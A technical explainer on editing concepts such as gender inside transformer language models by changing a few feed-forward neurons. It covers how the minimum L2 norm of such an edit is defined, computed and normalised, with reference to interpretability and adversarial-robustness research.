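# Editing a concept through a few neurons, and measuring the size of the change it takes

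## What it means to edit a concept inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Given the prompt "Tom was a cheerful little", a model trained on English text will normally prefer "boy" to "girl", meaning it gives "boy" a higher score. An internal edit keeps the prompt the same and changes some of the numbers inside the network so that "girl" scores higher. Changing "Tom" to "Anna" in the prompt, or swapping the words in the output, is trivial and doesn't count as an internal edit. Engineers want internal edits so they can correct an outdated fact or weaken a stereotype without retraining the model. Researchers also use them as experiments, since a small internal change that reverses an answer is some evidence about how the network arrived at it.

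### From the prompt to a score

Current language models are transformers. The model cuts the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers, for each of them. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. In the notation of Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, slightly simplified,

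$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + A^{l} + F^{l}$$

where $h^{l}$ is the vector at one token position after layer $l$, $A^{l}$ is the output of attention and $F^{l}$ the output of the feed-forward block. The running total $h$ is the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, the logit, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. (Real models also rescale the vector just before this multiplication, a step the equation leaves out.)

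The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position only. The information that Tom is male must therefore move from "Tom" to "little", and only attention moves information between positions. An edit can act at "Tom", before attention has moved the information, or at "little", shortly before the logits. Either edit can turn "boy" into "girl" here, but the two may affect the rest of the story differently.

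### The feed-forward block as a sum over neurons

Inside a feed-forward block, one matrix expands the incoming vector $x$ into a longer hidden layer, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate, and another matrix brings the result back to the original length. A neuron is one coordinate of that hidden layer, and its activation $a_i$ is the number it takes on a given input at a given position. Written out by neuron, and leaving aside a constant term, the block computes

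$$F(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i, \qquad a_i(x) = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

where $k_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, $v_i$ its output weights, and $f$ is the nonlinear function. Many recent models use a gated block, in which the activation is a product of two terms, $a_i(x) = (g_i \cdot x)\,\mathrm{Swish}(k_i \cdot x)$, with a further set of weights $g_i$ and a smooth function called Swish. As Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, write it, the output is still a sum of fixed vectors weighted by activations. Each neuron can push the residual stream in one direction only, forwards or backwards, and its activation sets how far.

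In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpreted this sum as a lookup in a key-value memory, and many later authors share this interpretation. The input weights $k_i$ are a key, and their product with $x$ is large when the text so far fits some pattern. The output weights $v_i$ are the value that the neuron contributes when the pattern is present. Unlike in a dictionary lookup, many keys match at once, to different degrees, and the block returns the weighted sum of their values.

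To test the reading, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer and gave human annotators the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word, and in the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows. The values were harder to match to words. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix and compared the top-ranked token with the word that followed the fragment that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and matched in up to 3.5% of cases in the layers above. That is well above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most values in the upper layers still did not match the next word.

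For gender, the values can still be easy to interpret. Yu and Ananiadou compared the prompts "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a" in Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, and found four units whose output vectors make one set of gendered words more likely and the other less likely. Three are feed-forward neurons, and the fourth is a coordinate inside an attention head.

| Unit | Positive activation raises | Positive activation lowers | Activation, "nurse" | Activation, "guard" |
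|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, neuron 17 | herself, woman, girl | himself, male, boy | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| Layer 14, neuron 6938 | himself, male, boy | herself, woman, girl | −0.06 | 0.18 |
| Layer 18, attention head 7, coordinate 56 | himself, gentleman, Mr | herself, actress, girl | −0.41 | 0.38 |
| Layer 20, neuron 3114 | herself, mother, woman | himself, son, boy | 1.09 | −0.03 |

A negative activation reverses a neuron's effect, so all four neurons favour "woman" after "nurse" and "man" after "guard". The table also suggests that raising the activation of neuron 3114 in layer 20 on the prompt about Tom would make "girl" more likely relative to "boy". The neurons in layers 11 and 14 work less directly. Yu and Ananiadou find that they mainly activate neurons in later layers, and a change to them spreads through all the computation that follows.

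Reading neurons in this way has two limits. First, a block's output rarely comes from one neuron. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the block's top word was not the top word of any single neuron. Second, in the middle layers, multiplying an output vector by the unembedding matrix often gives nonsense. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, attributes this to the residual stream using rotated coordinates in those layers. Even in a transformer that he trained specifically to have readable units, most units responded to a recognisable condition, but only about half wrote something that decoded to a category of words.

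Researchers also disagree about whether neurons are a good unit. The main alternative is the sparse feature, a direction in activation space. An auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder learns these directions so that few features are active at a time. Ye and colleagues compared neurons and sparse features on standard interpretability tests and found that they scored similarly. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, small classifiers that predicted properties of the text reached 0.876 accuracy from neurons and 0.879 from sparse features. This removes one reason to dismiss neurons in advance, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a transformer with random weights reached 0.837 on the same test.

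### A word, an attribute and a fact

Turning "boy" into "girl" might mean changing only the next word in one context. The edit then succeeds if the model ranks "girl" above "boy" after that prompt, even if it continues "Tom was a cheerful little girl, and his mother..."

Or it might mean changing an attribute of an entity, here the gender that the model assigns to Tom. This target is wider because the attribute appears in many words. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, built a benchmark that sorts gendered predictions by what the prompt supplies and what the model has to fill in. From the name "Mary", for instance, a model may have to produce a pronoun ("Mary is nice, isn't she"), a label ("Mary identifies as female") or a noun ("Mary is a mother"). An edit to the attribute ought to move all of these together. (Names are an imperfect guide to the gender of actual people, as Veloso and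 Schütze acknowledge.)

An experiment by Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, comes close to this. When asked to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis, OLMo-7B-Instruct described a woman 94% of the time. The researchers ran the sentence "The patient is Male", took the feed-forward activations of layer 18 at the word "Male", and copied them into the same layer at the last token of the disease name. Copying them at their original strength did not flip the gender, but at double strength or more, every description was of a man. In one example, "Ms. Sarah Johnson", female, became "Mr. John Smith", male, with the same list of diagnoses. The title, name and stated gender changed together, as one would expect if the edit had reached an attribute of the patient. In a separate test with activations from the word "prostate",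 the pronoun flipped in 25 of 26 sentences about people in various professions. Because the researchers replaced a whole layer's activations at one position, their result does not show whether changing a few neurons would have been enough.

Another kind of target is a stored fact, usually written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). The edit replaces the object. Most published work on "knowledge editing" concerns facts of this kind, and Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that most of it aims to get isolated factual updates right. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, give a more general formal definition, in which an edit is any pair of an input and a desired output that the original model does not give.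 The edit succeeds if the edited model gives that output. Further tests check whether the edit carries over to similar inputs and leaves the outputs for unrelated inputs unchanged.

Editing a model to continue "Tom was a cheerful little" with "girl" fits that definition, but it is unclear which inputs count as "similar". If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it is fairly clear that every rephrasing of the question of where it is should now yield Rome. The edit to Tom might properly cover every sentence about this Tom, every Tom in any story, or only this sentence, depending on the intended target. Results from factual editing therefore do not transfer automatically to concepts like gender.

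Vary the target concepts as we may, a distinction between them also doesn't guarantee that the model represents them in separate parts. Veloso and Schütze looked for the smallest parts of Llama-3.1-8B that recover at least 80% of its behaviour on each type of gendered prediction. The part they found for predictions based on stereotypes ("The nurse identifies as female") recovered all of the performance on predictions based on an explicit pronoun ("She identifies as female"). They conclude that stereotype and factual gender are severely entangled, both in individual neurons and in larger circuits.

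### Changing weights and changing activations

A weight edit is a lasting change to the model's parameters. ROME, a well-known example, edits the last matrix $W$ of a feed-forward block. It treats the whole vector of activations as a single key $k_*$. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this coarser key-value reading with the neuron-by-neuron one. ROME adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$ so that $(W + \Delta)k_*$ equals a new value $v_*$ that leads to the desired answer. The model uses the changed matrix in every later computation.

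An activation edit changes the numbers while the model runs and leaves the weights as they were. You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, masked neurons associated with particular genders in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 while the models rewrote sentences, then restored the original computation before the next condition. Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, clamped a "dog" unit in Llama 3.1 8B, after which the model always discussed dogs when asked about its favourite animal. (His unit is a coordinate of the up-projection, one of the two terms that a gated block multiplies to get an activation.)

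The sum over neurons makes the difference precise. Let $S$ be the set of neurons one is willing to touch. For a single prompt, an activation edit that adds $\delta_i$ to each activation and a weight edit that adds $\Delta v_i$ to each output vector change the block's output by

$$\sum_{i \in S} \delta_i\, v_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i \in S} a_i(x)\, \Delta v_i$$

respectively. The activation edit can push only along output vectors that the neurons already have, but it works even on a neuron that is silent on this prompt. The weight edit can push in any direction. Through a silent neuron, though, it has no effect, and on every other prompt where the neuron is active it does have one, wanted or not.

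### The margin, and when an edit succeeds

To say whether "girl" has overtaken "boy", and by how much, it is enough to subtract one logit from the other:

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{boy}) - \text{logit}(\text{girl}) = \log \frac{p(\text{boy})}{p(\text{girl})}$$

Here $m$ is the margin. The second equality holds because softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels. A margin of 2 means that "boy" is about 7.4 times as probable as "girl". The edit succeeds when the margin falls below zero. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) uses the same measure for other pairs of words and does not count exact ties, which are common when a model computes in 16-bit numbers.

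Tokenizers usually give a word with a space in front of it a different token from the same word without one, so the measurement can be wrong unless "boy" in the formula means the form that continues the prompt. *Guilt by Association* (2026) handles a similar problem by adding up the probabilities of several gendered words, with and without the space, before taking the ratio.

A negative margin is also a weaker result than a successful edit as Mazzia and colleagues and Ren and colleagues define it, because they require the model to output the new answer, while the margin compares only two tokens. After "The nurse is a", Llama-7B ranked "woman" 15th and "man" 109th, so it favoured "woman" over "man" even though fourteen other tokens ranked above both. Yavuz therefore checked generated text as well. He asked Qwen3-1.7B questions that take two steps to answer, and copied in the activations of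 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone. The margin flipped in 10 of 11 cases, but the generated answer began with the expected word in only 9. Such gaps can arise when another token comes first, as in "Albert Einstein was born", where the expected word was "Einstein". The margin is still the better measure of an edit, because it varies continuously and shows how far a failed edit fell short.

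Three questions remain about any edit of this kind: which neurons to change, how large the change has to be, and what its success shows about the model. Neurons can be ranked by their activation, by how far each pushes the logits, or with the help of causal tracing, which corrupts the input and then restores internal states one at a time to find which ones bring back the original answer. The number of neurons changed is a poor guide to the size of an edit. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the parameters of just two neurons in layer 2 of Llama-7B, accuracy on arithmetic fell from 51.9% to 7.5%. A more informative measure is the L2 norm of the change, which is the square root of the summed squares of the individual changes.

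The hardest of the three questions is what a successful edit shows. Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT2-XL, an older 48-layer model, complete "Elon Musk was born in" with "Germany". They then multiplied the residual stream at each layer by the unembedding matrix to see at which layer the answer appeared. In the original model, tokens pointing to South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39. In the edited model, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. This is a single example, but the edited model seems to have reached the new answer by a different route from the one the original model used for the old fact.

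## The smallest change that works: the L2 norm as a cost

Many neurons will turn "boy" into "girl" if a researcher changes them enough, so success alone is weak evidence about the neurons. The size of the change required is more informative, and the minimum edit norm measures it.

Fix a prompt, a set $S$ of neurons, and the token positions at which to change them. Let $\delta_i$ be the amount added to the activation of neuron $i$, and let $m(\delta)$ be the margin that the model then computes. The minimum edit norm is

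$$N(S) = \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(\delta) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every } i \notin S$$

where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the L2 norm of the change. At a margin of exactly zero the two words tie, so a successful edit has to go slightly further than $N(S)$, by as little as one likes. If the model already prefers "girl", $N(S)$ is zero, and if no change to $S$ closes the margin, it is infinite. Only the amounts that the researcher adds count. Raising a neuron in layer 11 may alter hundreds of activations in later layers, and those alterations are free.

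The definition comes from research on image classifiers. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at a given image as the L2 norm of the smallest change to the pixels that alters the label. *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) defines a "flip point" as an input that gives two classes equal scores, both higher than the score of any other class, and looks for the flip point closest to a given input. Several flip points may be equally close, but the smallest distance is unique. Similarly, two different edits can tie for smallest, but $N(S)$ is still a single number. The definition above doesn't require "girl" to outrank the whole vocabulary, and adding that condition could increase $N(S)$ but never decrease it.

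For images, the norm is a proxy for how visible a change is to a person, though Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that it is an imperfect one. People don't look at a language model's activations, so there the norm has to be a proxy for how much the edit disturbs the rest of the computation. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) use it this way in *LiSeCo*. They look for the smallest change that moves a model's activations into an allowed region, such as one associated with non-toxic text, so that the output stays close to what the model would have written without the edit. In their tests, this produced more natural text than the other methods they compared. That result supports keeping edits small, but it doesn't show whether the L2 norm is the right way to measure their size.

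### The linear solution

For small changes, each unit added to neuron $i$ lowers the margin by about its sensitivity $g_i$, so

$$m(\delta) \approx m - g \cdot \delta = m - \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, \delta_i$$

where $m$ on the right is the original margin. Closing it requires $g \cdot \delta = m$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality $g \cdot \delta$ is at most $\|g\|\,\|\delta\|$, so $\|\delta\|$ must be at least $m/\|g\|$. A change of exactly that length works only if it points in the same direction as $g$:

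$$\delta^* = \frac{m}{\|g\|^2}\, g, \qquad \|\delta^*\| = \frac{m}{\|g\|}$$

Each neuron therefore changes in proportion to its sensitivity. The activations at which "boy" and "girl" tie form a flat surface, and $\delta^*$ is the perpendicular from the current activations to that surface.

If the margin is 3 and two neurons have sensitivities 1.5 and 2.0, then $\|g\| = 2.5$ and the smallest change is (0.72, 0.96), with a norm of 1.2. The first neuron lowers the margin by 1.08 and the second by 1.92, for a total of 3. Using only one neuron would take a larger change, 2.0 for the first or 1.5 for the second. Raising both neurons by 0.86 gives a norm of 1.21, so an edit can miss the ideal proportions and still be nearly minimal.

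Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive this formula for linear image classifiers. Cheng and Amo Alonso apply it to language models, replacing the margin with a linear probe, a small classifier trained to estimate an attribute such as toxicity from the activations. Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, apply it to models that describe images. When the model's attention to the image falls below a threshold, they add the smallest correction that restores it. The correction can be small where attention is highly sensitive to the vector they are changing. The formula gives the exact minimum here because their attention score is linear in that vector. It only estimates the minimum for the margin between two words, which is not linear in the activations.

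### The cost of changing output weights

A weight edit has a similar solution if one counts only the direct path, meaning the part of the block's output that stays in the residual stream unaltered until the model computes the logits. Let $o$ be the vector of activations of the neurons in $S$ at the last position. Let $d$ be the "girl" row of the unembedding matrix minus the "boy" row, including the final rescaling, which one treats as fixed. If the output vector of neuron $i$ changes by $\Delta v_i$, the margin falls by

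$$d \cdot \sum_{i \in S} o_i\, \Delta v_i$$

Any part of $\Delta v_i$ perpendicular to $d$ adds length without moving the margin, so the best change to every output vector lies along $d$. What remains is the problem already solved, with $o_i \|d\|$ in the place of the sensitivities. The solution is

$$\Delta v_i = \frac{m\, o_i}{\|o\|^2\, \|d\|^2}\, d, \qquad \text{with norm} \quad \frac{m}{\|o\|\,\|d\|}$$

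where the norm covers all the changed weights together.

Activation edits are therefore cheap where sensitivity is high, and weight edits are cheap where activation is high. These need not be the same neurons. Suppose again that the margin is 3, that $\|d\|$ is 1.5, and that the edit may touch only one of two neurons:

| | Activation | Sensitivity | Norm of activation edit | Norm of weight edit |
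|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 4.0 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Neuron B | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 20 |

A is the obvious choice for one kind of edit and B for the other. The last two columns are in different units, so the 0.5 and the 1.5 can't be compared. On the direct path, the neuron's sensitivity is $v_i \cdot d$, where $v_i$ is its output vector, so the usefulness of an activation edit depends on what the neuron already writes. The weight formula doesn't contain $v_i$. A weight edit adds new content to the neuron's output, so any strongly active neuron will do, even if it had nothing to do with gender.

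The direct path is a good approximation in the last layers but can be a poor one in earlier layers. For example, Yu and Ananiadou's gender neurons in layers 11 and 14 work mostly by activating later neurons, which the calculation ignores. Replacing $d$ with the gradient of the girl-minus-boy logit difference with respect to the residual stream just after the edited block includes this indirect effect. The formula is otherwise the same, but its result is now an estimate for small changes.

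### Finding the norm when the model is not linear

Suppose the margin depends on a single neuron as $m(\delta) = 3 - 4\tanh(\delta/2)$, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. The sensitivity at the start is 2, so the linear formula estimates that a change of 1.5 will bring the margin to zero. At $\delta = 1.5$ the margin is still 0.46, and it doesn't reach zero until 1.95. If the margin had started at 5, no change to this neuron would have brought it to zero. Transformers behave similarly because they rescale the residual stream before computing the logits. A neuron pushed far enough can dominate the vector, but it can't move the margin without limit.

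The gradient can also give the wrong direction for changing a unit. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, used gradients to pick the 16 units (coordinates of attention-head outputs) in Llama 3.2 3B that were predicted to most raise the correct answer's logit in an English-to-French task. Changing some of these units lowered that logit instead. The best strength for one unit also depended on the strength of another. Ernst and colleagues tested changes as large as the usual difference between prompts with and without worked examples, and they used a modified gradient that they expected to be more robust than the raw one. The raw gradient might still have had the right sign for very small changes, but changing the model's output word often takes a larger edit.

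The simplest way to handle a curved margin is to fix a direction, for example that of $g$, and search only for the strength. The search starts with one strength that fails and one that succeeds, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the crossing, and repeats. *Geometry matters* (2020) applies this bisection to text classifiers, moving each of 500 Yelp reviews along one direction until its classification changes. The required strength correlated only moderately, at about −0.4 for all three types of classifier, with an eigenvalue that measures how fragile a review is to small changes. Bisection is reliable if the margin crosses zero once along the chosen line, but it cannot find a smaller edit in a different direction.

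*DeepFool* instead repeats the linear step. Starting from no change, it computes

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \frac{m(\delta)}{\|g(\delta)\|^2}\, g(\delta)$$

with the margin and the sensitivities measured afresh each time, and stops when the label changes. In the tanh example, the successive values are 1.50, 1.89 and 1.94, already close to the exact answer. Since the steps can end exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the final change by 2% to get across. They say plainly that the method is greedy and may not reach the true minimum. With more than one neuron, the steps can bend on the way to the boundary and arrive at a point that isn't the nearest one.

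Carlini and Wagner turn the condition into a penalty. For two words, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(m(\delta),\, 0\big)$$

which gradient descent can handle. If $c$ is too small, the cheapest option is to leave the activations almost alone and accept the penalty. If $c$ is too large, the first steps rush towards the boundary and ignore the length of the route. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest $c$ that still produced a success, with 20 rounds of binary search and 10,000 gradient steps in each. They also compared seven versions of the penalty and found that the best produced changes about a third as long as the worst. The best was a difference of logits, as the margin is. Penalties based on probabilities did badly because their gradients are minute near the original input and grow enormously near the boundary, so that no single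 $c$ suits the whole search.

Minimizing the change is harder when an edit spans several layers. Cheng and Amo Alonso first set out to minimize the total squared change over all the layers they edit, but each layer's response to the layers before it is too irregular for a formula. They instead find the smallest change at each layer separately. These changes can add up to more than the smallest joint edit, since one well-placed early change might have made several later ones unnecessary.

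A successful edit with any of these methods shows that the minimum is no greater than that edit's norm, but not that nothing smaller would work. A solver therefore gives only an upper bound. A lower bound requires a proof, which Carlini and Wagner describe as much harder to obtain in practice. The upper bound can be far above the minimum. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues believed that the changes found by their method, *DeepFool*, were close to minimal. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, these changes were about 25 times smaller than those of an older one-step method. (The older method was designed to limit the largest change to any pixel, so comparing L2 norms puts it at a disadvantage.) A year later, Carlini and Wagner ran *DeepFool* and their own solver on the same classifier of small photographs. The average norms were 0.85 for *DeepFool* and 0.17 for their solver, so *DeepFool*'s figure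 was five times too high.

A weak solver can reverse a conclusion. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect classifiers, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, so nearby flip points seemed to have disappeared. Carlini and Wagner's solver still succeeded every time. The average norm rose from 1.36 to 1.7 on handwritten digits and from 0.17 to 0.36 on small photographs, but distillation had worked mainly by making the gradients useless to the earlier attacks. Similarly, a set of neurons may seem to need a large change only because the search got stuck. Starting the search from several random points, as Carlini and Wagner do, makes this less likely. A comparison of neuron sets should use the same solver and the same number of attempts for every set.

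### Why the sets must be equal in size

Adding neurons to the set never raises the minimum norm. If every neuron in $S$ also belongs to a larger set $T$, any edit to $S$ is also an edit to $T$ that leaves the extra neurons alone, so $N(T) \le N(S)$. If a solver returns a larger minimum for $T$ than for $S$, it has failed. In the linear case, the smallest edit to $k$ neurons with the same sensitivity $s$ has norm $m/(s\sqrt{k})$, so using four times as many neurons halves the norm. A hundred neurons with a sensitivity of 0.2 therefore need an edit of the same norm as one neuron with a sensitivity of 2.

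A method that selects 200 neurons will therefore tend to beat one that selects 10, even if it chose the 200 at random. A fair comparison fixes both the number of neurons and the number of token positions, since changing one neuron at five positions gives the solver five numbers to adjust. Random sets of the same size make a natural baseline. Comparisons between models are harder because their layers differ in width. Carlini and Wagner make a similar point about images. Their changes to ImageNet pictures touched more pixels than their changes to handwritten digits, but each ImageNet picture had 114 times as many pixels.

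The prompt has to be the same too, or at least come from the same collection. Averaging $N(S)$ over many prompts gives the typical size of an edit tailored to each prompt. A single change that works on all of them must be at least as large as the largest of these edits, and is usually larger.

### The scale of a neuron is partly arbitrary

A more serious objection concerns the unit in which activations are measured. A gated neuron has the activation $a_i(x) = (u_i \cdot x)\,\mathrm{Swish}(k_i \cdot x)$, where $u_i$ is the neuron's share of the up-projection (earlier written $g_i$, but $g$ now stands for sensitivity). *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) calls $u_i$ the linear input vector and $k_i$ the gate vector. If we double $u_i$ and halve the output vector $v_i$, the activation doubles on every input, but the product $a_i v_i$ stays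 the same, and so does everything the model computes from it. Each unit of activation now moves the margin half as far, so an activation edit confined to this neuron must be twice as large as before, while a weight edit confined to it need only be half as large. The minimum edit norm therefore depends on how the weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't change what the model computes.

With more than one neuron, rescaling can also change their order of sensitivity. In the example with sensitivities 1.5 and 2.0, rescaling the second neuron in this way reduces its sensitivity to 1.0. The L2 norm of the smallest change that works rises from 1.2 to 1.66, and the second neuron becomes the less sensitive of the two.

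Doubling is only one case. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that one can multiply each neuron's up-projection weights by any nonzero number, as long as one divides its output weights by the same number. The number can be negative, so even the sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) chooses these factors to make a model's stored weights more repetitive and therefore easier to compress. It uses powers of two, which ordinary computer arithmetic can multiply by without rounding. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) raises the same objection to gradient norms, which change under the rescaling although the function does not.

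The objection has limits. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains that the gate vector $k_i$ cannot be rescaled this way, because Swish is curved and doubling its input does not double its output. By the same reasoning, older ungated blocks with a similarly curved function have no exact rescaling, though blocks with the piecewise-linear ReLU function do. The scale in a trained model is also not wholly accidental. Training commonly includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, and for a given function that penalty is lowest when $u_i$ and $v_i$ are equally long. But training need not reach that balance, so a raw norm partly reflects the history of the weights.

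One fix is to measure the length of the vector the edit adds to the residual stream, $\|\sum_i \delta_i v_i\|$, instead of $\|\delta\|$. Rescaling a neuron changes $\delta_i$ and $v_i$ by inverse factors, so this length stays the same. Using this length assumes, however, that a unit of change matters equally in every direction of the residual stream.

### Relative and variance-scaled norms

The most common correction is to divide the norm of the edit by the norm of the original activations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report their results this way. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, use a normalized distance between the original and edited vectors, because the strength settings of different editing methods are not comparable. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) changes the tense of generated text by adding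 a vector to the residual stream, which took strengths of 5 to 25 in Llama-8B and 100 to 250 in Qwen-7B. Much of this difference is probably due to Qwen's activations being generally longer, so the raw figures don't show that tense is about ten times harder to change in Qwen.

Dividing by the activation norm removes a scale that all the neurons share, but not one that differs from neuron to neuron. If the two neurons in the running example have activations of 0.5 and 1.2, the activation norm is 1.3 and the relative cost is $1.2/1.3 = 0.92$. After the doubling and halving of the second neuron, the relative cost is 0.68, although the model is the same. The choice of denominator can also bias a comparison. Dividing by the norm of the activations of $S$ alone gives a set of strongly active neurons a low relative cost simply because they are active. Dividing by the norm of the whole layer avoids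 this.

Using a relative norm also assumes that length is a sensible measure of the size of a change. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) partly supports this. In seven language models, probes could identify concepts about as well from activation vectors rescaled to a standard length as from the originals, while probes given only the length performed near chance. Concepts seem to lie mainly in the direction of the vector, so dividing by its length loses little. But this also means that two changes with equal relative norms can have very different effects if one turns the vector and the other only stretches it.

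Scaling each neuron by its normal variation deals with the rescaling problem exactly. Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of neuron $i$'s activation over ordinary text, and measure each change as $\delta_i/\sigma_i$. The minimum becomes

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2\, g_i^2}}$$

Doubling a neuron's activation doubles $\sigma_i$ and halves $g_i$, and the two changes cancel. Using this cost means assuming that a change is harmless if it stays within a neuron's usual range. That is plausible, but it gives a high cost to moving a neuron that is silent on most text, even one that is silent because it responds to something as specific as the gender of a named child. The result also depends on which text counts as ordinary. Ernst and colleagues use a different unit, the average difference in a neuron's activation between prompts where the model performs a task and prompts where it doesn't.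 This unit also cancels any rescaling and fits the target more closely, but it rules out any neuron whose average activation is the same in both groups.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from a similar complaint, that the plain L2 norm treats a change in every direction as equally costly, and arrive at nearly the opposite weighting. Their cost for a change $\delta$ to a vector in the residual stream is

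$$\delta^{\top} \Sigma\, \delta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[h h^{\top}]$$

where the average runs over activation vectors $h$ from a reference text. A direction along which activations are often large is expensive here, on the grounds that many features share it and a change would disturb them all. To see how far the two weightings diverge, apply both to the running example, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 0.5 and activations that average zero and vary independently:

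| Cost | Change to neuron 1 | Change to neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain L2 norm | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Each change divided by normal variation | 1.80 | 0.15 |
| Each change multiplied by normal variation, after Nguyen and colleagues | 0.07 | 1.45 |

All three edits bring the margin to zero, and each is the smallest by its own standard. Dividing keeps the neurons inside their normal range, while multiplying avoids the directions that the model uses most. Some evidence supports multiplying. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy on six benchmarks fell as their measure of damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. These correlations alone don't show that plain length would have predicted accuracy any worse. But their method also changed behaviour more successfully than one that is optimal when all directions are weighted equally, while preserving the model's performance.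 However, they work on the residual stream, and applying their weighting to the neurons of a gated block would make the rescaling problem worse, because doubling a neuron's activation would double both the change it needs and the weight on that change.

### Counting neurons or summing changes

The L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many neurons an edit changes and ignores by how much. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes. In a linear model, the smallest L1 norm is $m/\max_i |g_i|$, reached by putting the whole change on the most sensitive neuron. In the running example, that means raising the second neuron by 1.5 and leaving the first alone. Minimising the L1 norm thus favours edits to few neurons, whereas minimising the L2 norm spreads the change over all of them. The L1 norm is just as vulnerable to rescaling, which can switch the smallest edit abruptly from one neuron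 to another. Once the second neuron's sensitivity has dropped to 1.0, the smallest L1 edit leaves it unchanged and raises the first neuron by 2.0.

Rescaling does not affect L0, since a changed neuron counts as one on any scale. Its weakness is that it ignores the size of each change. In a linear model, any single neuron with a non-zero sensitivity can close the margin, so the smallest count is always one, even if that neuron has to change by a thousand times its usual range. L0 can also be very large for a change nobody could see. Carlini and Wagner could make an ImageNet classifier give any label they chose by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which counts as a huge edit when measured by the number of pixels changed. The count also depends on the unit. Changing a single sparse feature is one change in an autoencoder's dictionary, but it typically changes a great many neurons.

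The count is also hard to minimize by gradient descent, because it changes in whole-number jumps and has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner instead run their L2 solver repeatedly. They start with every coordinate free to change, find a small successful edit, and freeze the coordinate that contributed least to it, measured by its gradient times its change. They repeat this until the solver can't find a successful edit. The surviving set is small but may not be the smallest. Ernst and colleagues set the number of units in advance, then adjust which units they use and how strongly. Between 1 and 64 units were typically enough to make a model perform a task without worked examples, but that result limits only the number of units changed, not the size of the changes. Fixing the number of neurons and then minimizing a scaled L2 norm within that limit accounts for both.

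## Choosing neurons by activation or by contribution to the output

Researchers who limit an edit to a few neurons still have to choose which ones to change, and there are too many combinations to test them all. BERT-base, a small early transformer that fills in blanks in sentences, has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so there are about 77 quadrillion possible sets of four. Researchers therefore score each neuron separately and select those with the highest scores.

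### What each score measures

The simplest method scores each neuron by its activation at the last position of the prompt and keeps the top $k$. The ranking does not depend on the answer, so the method picks the same neurons whether the aim is to turn "boy" into "girl" or into "dog".

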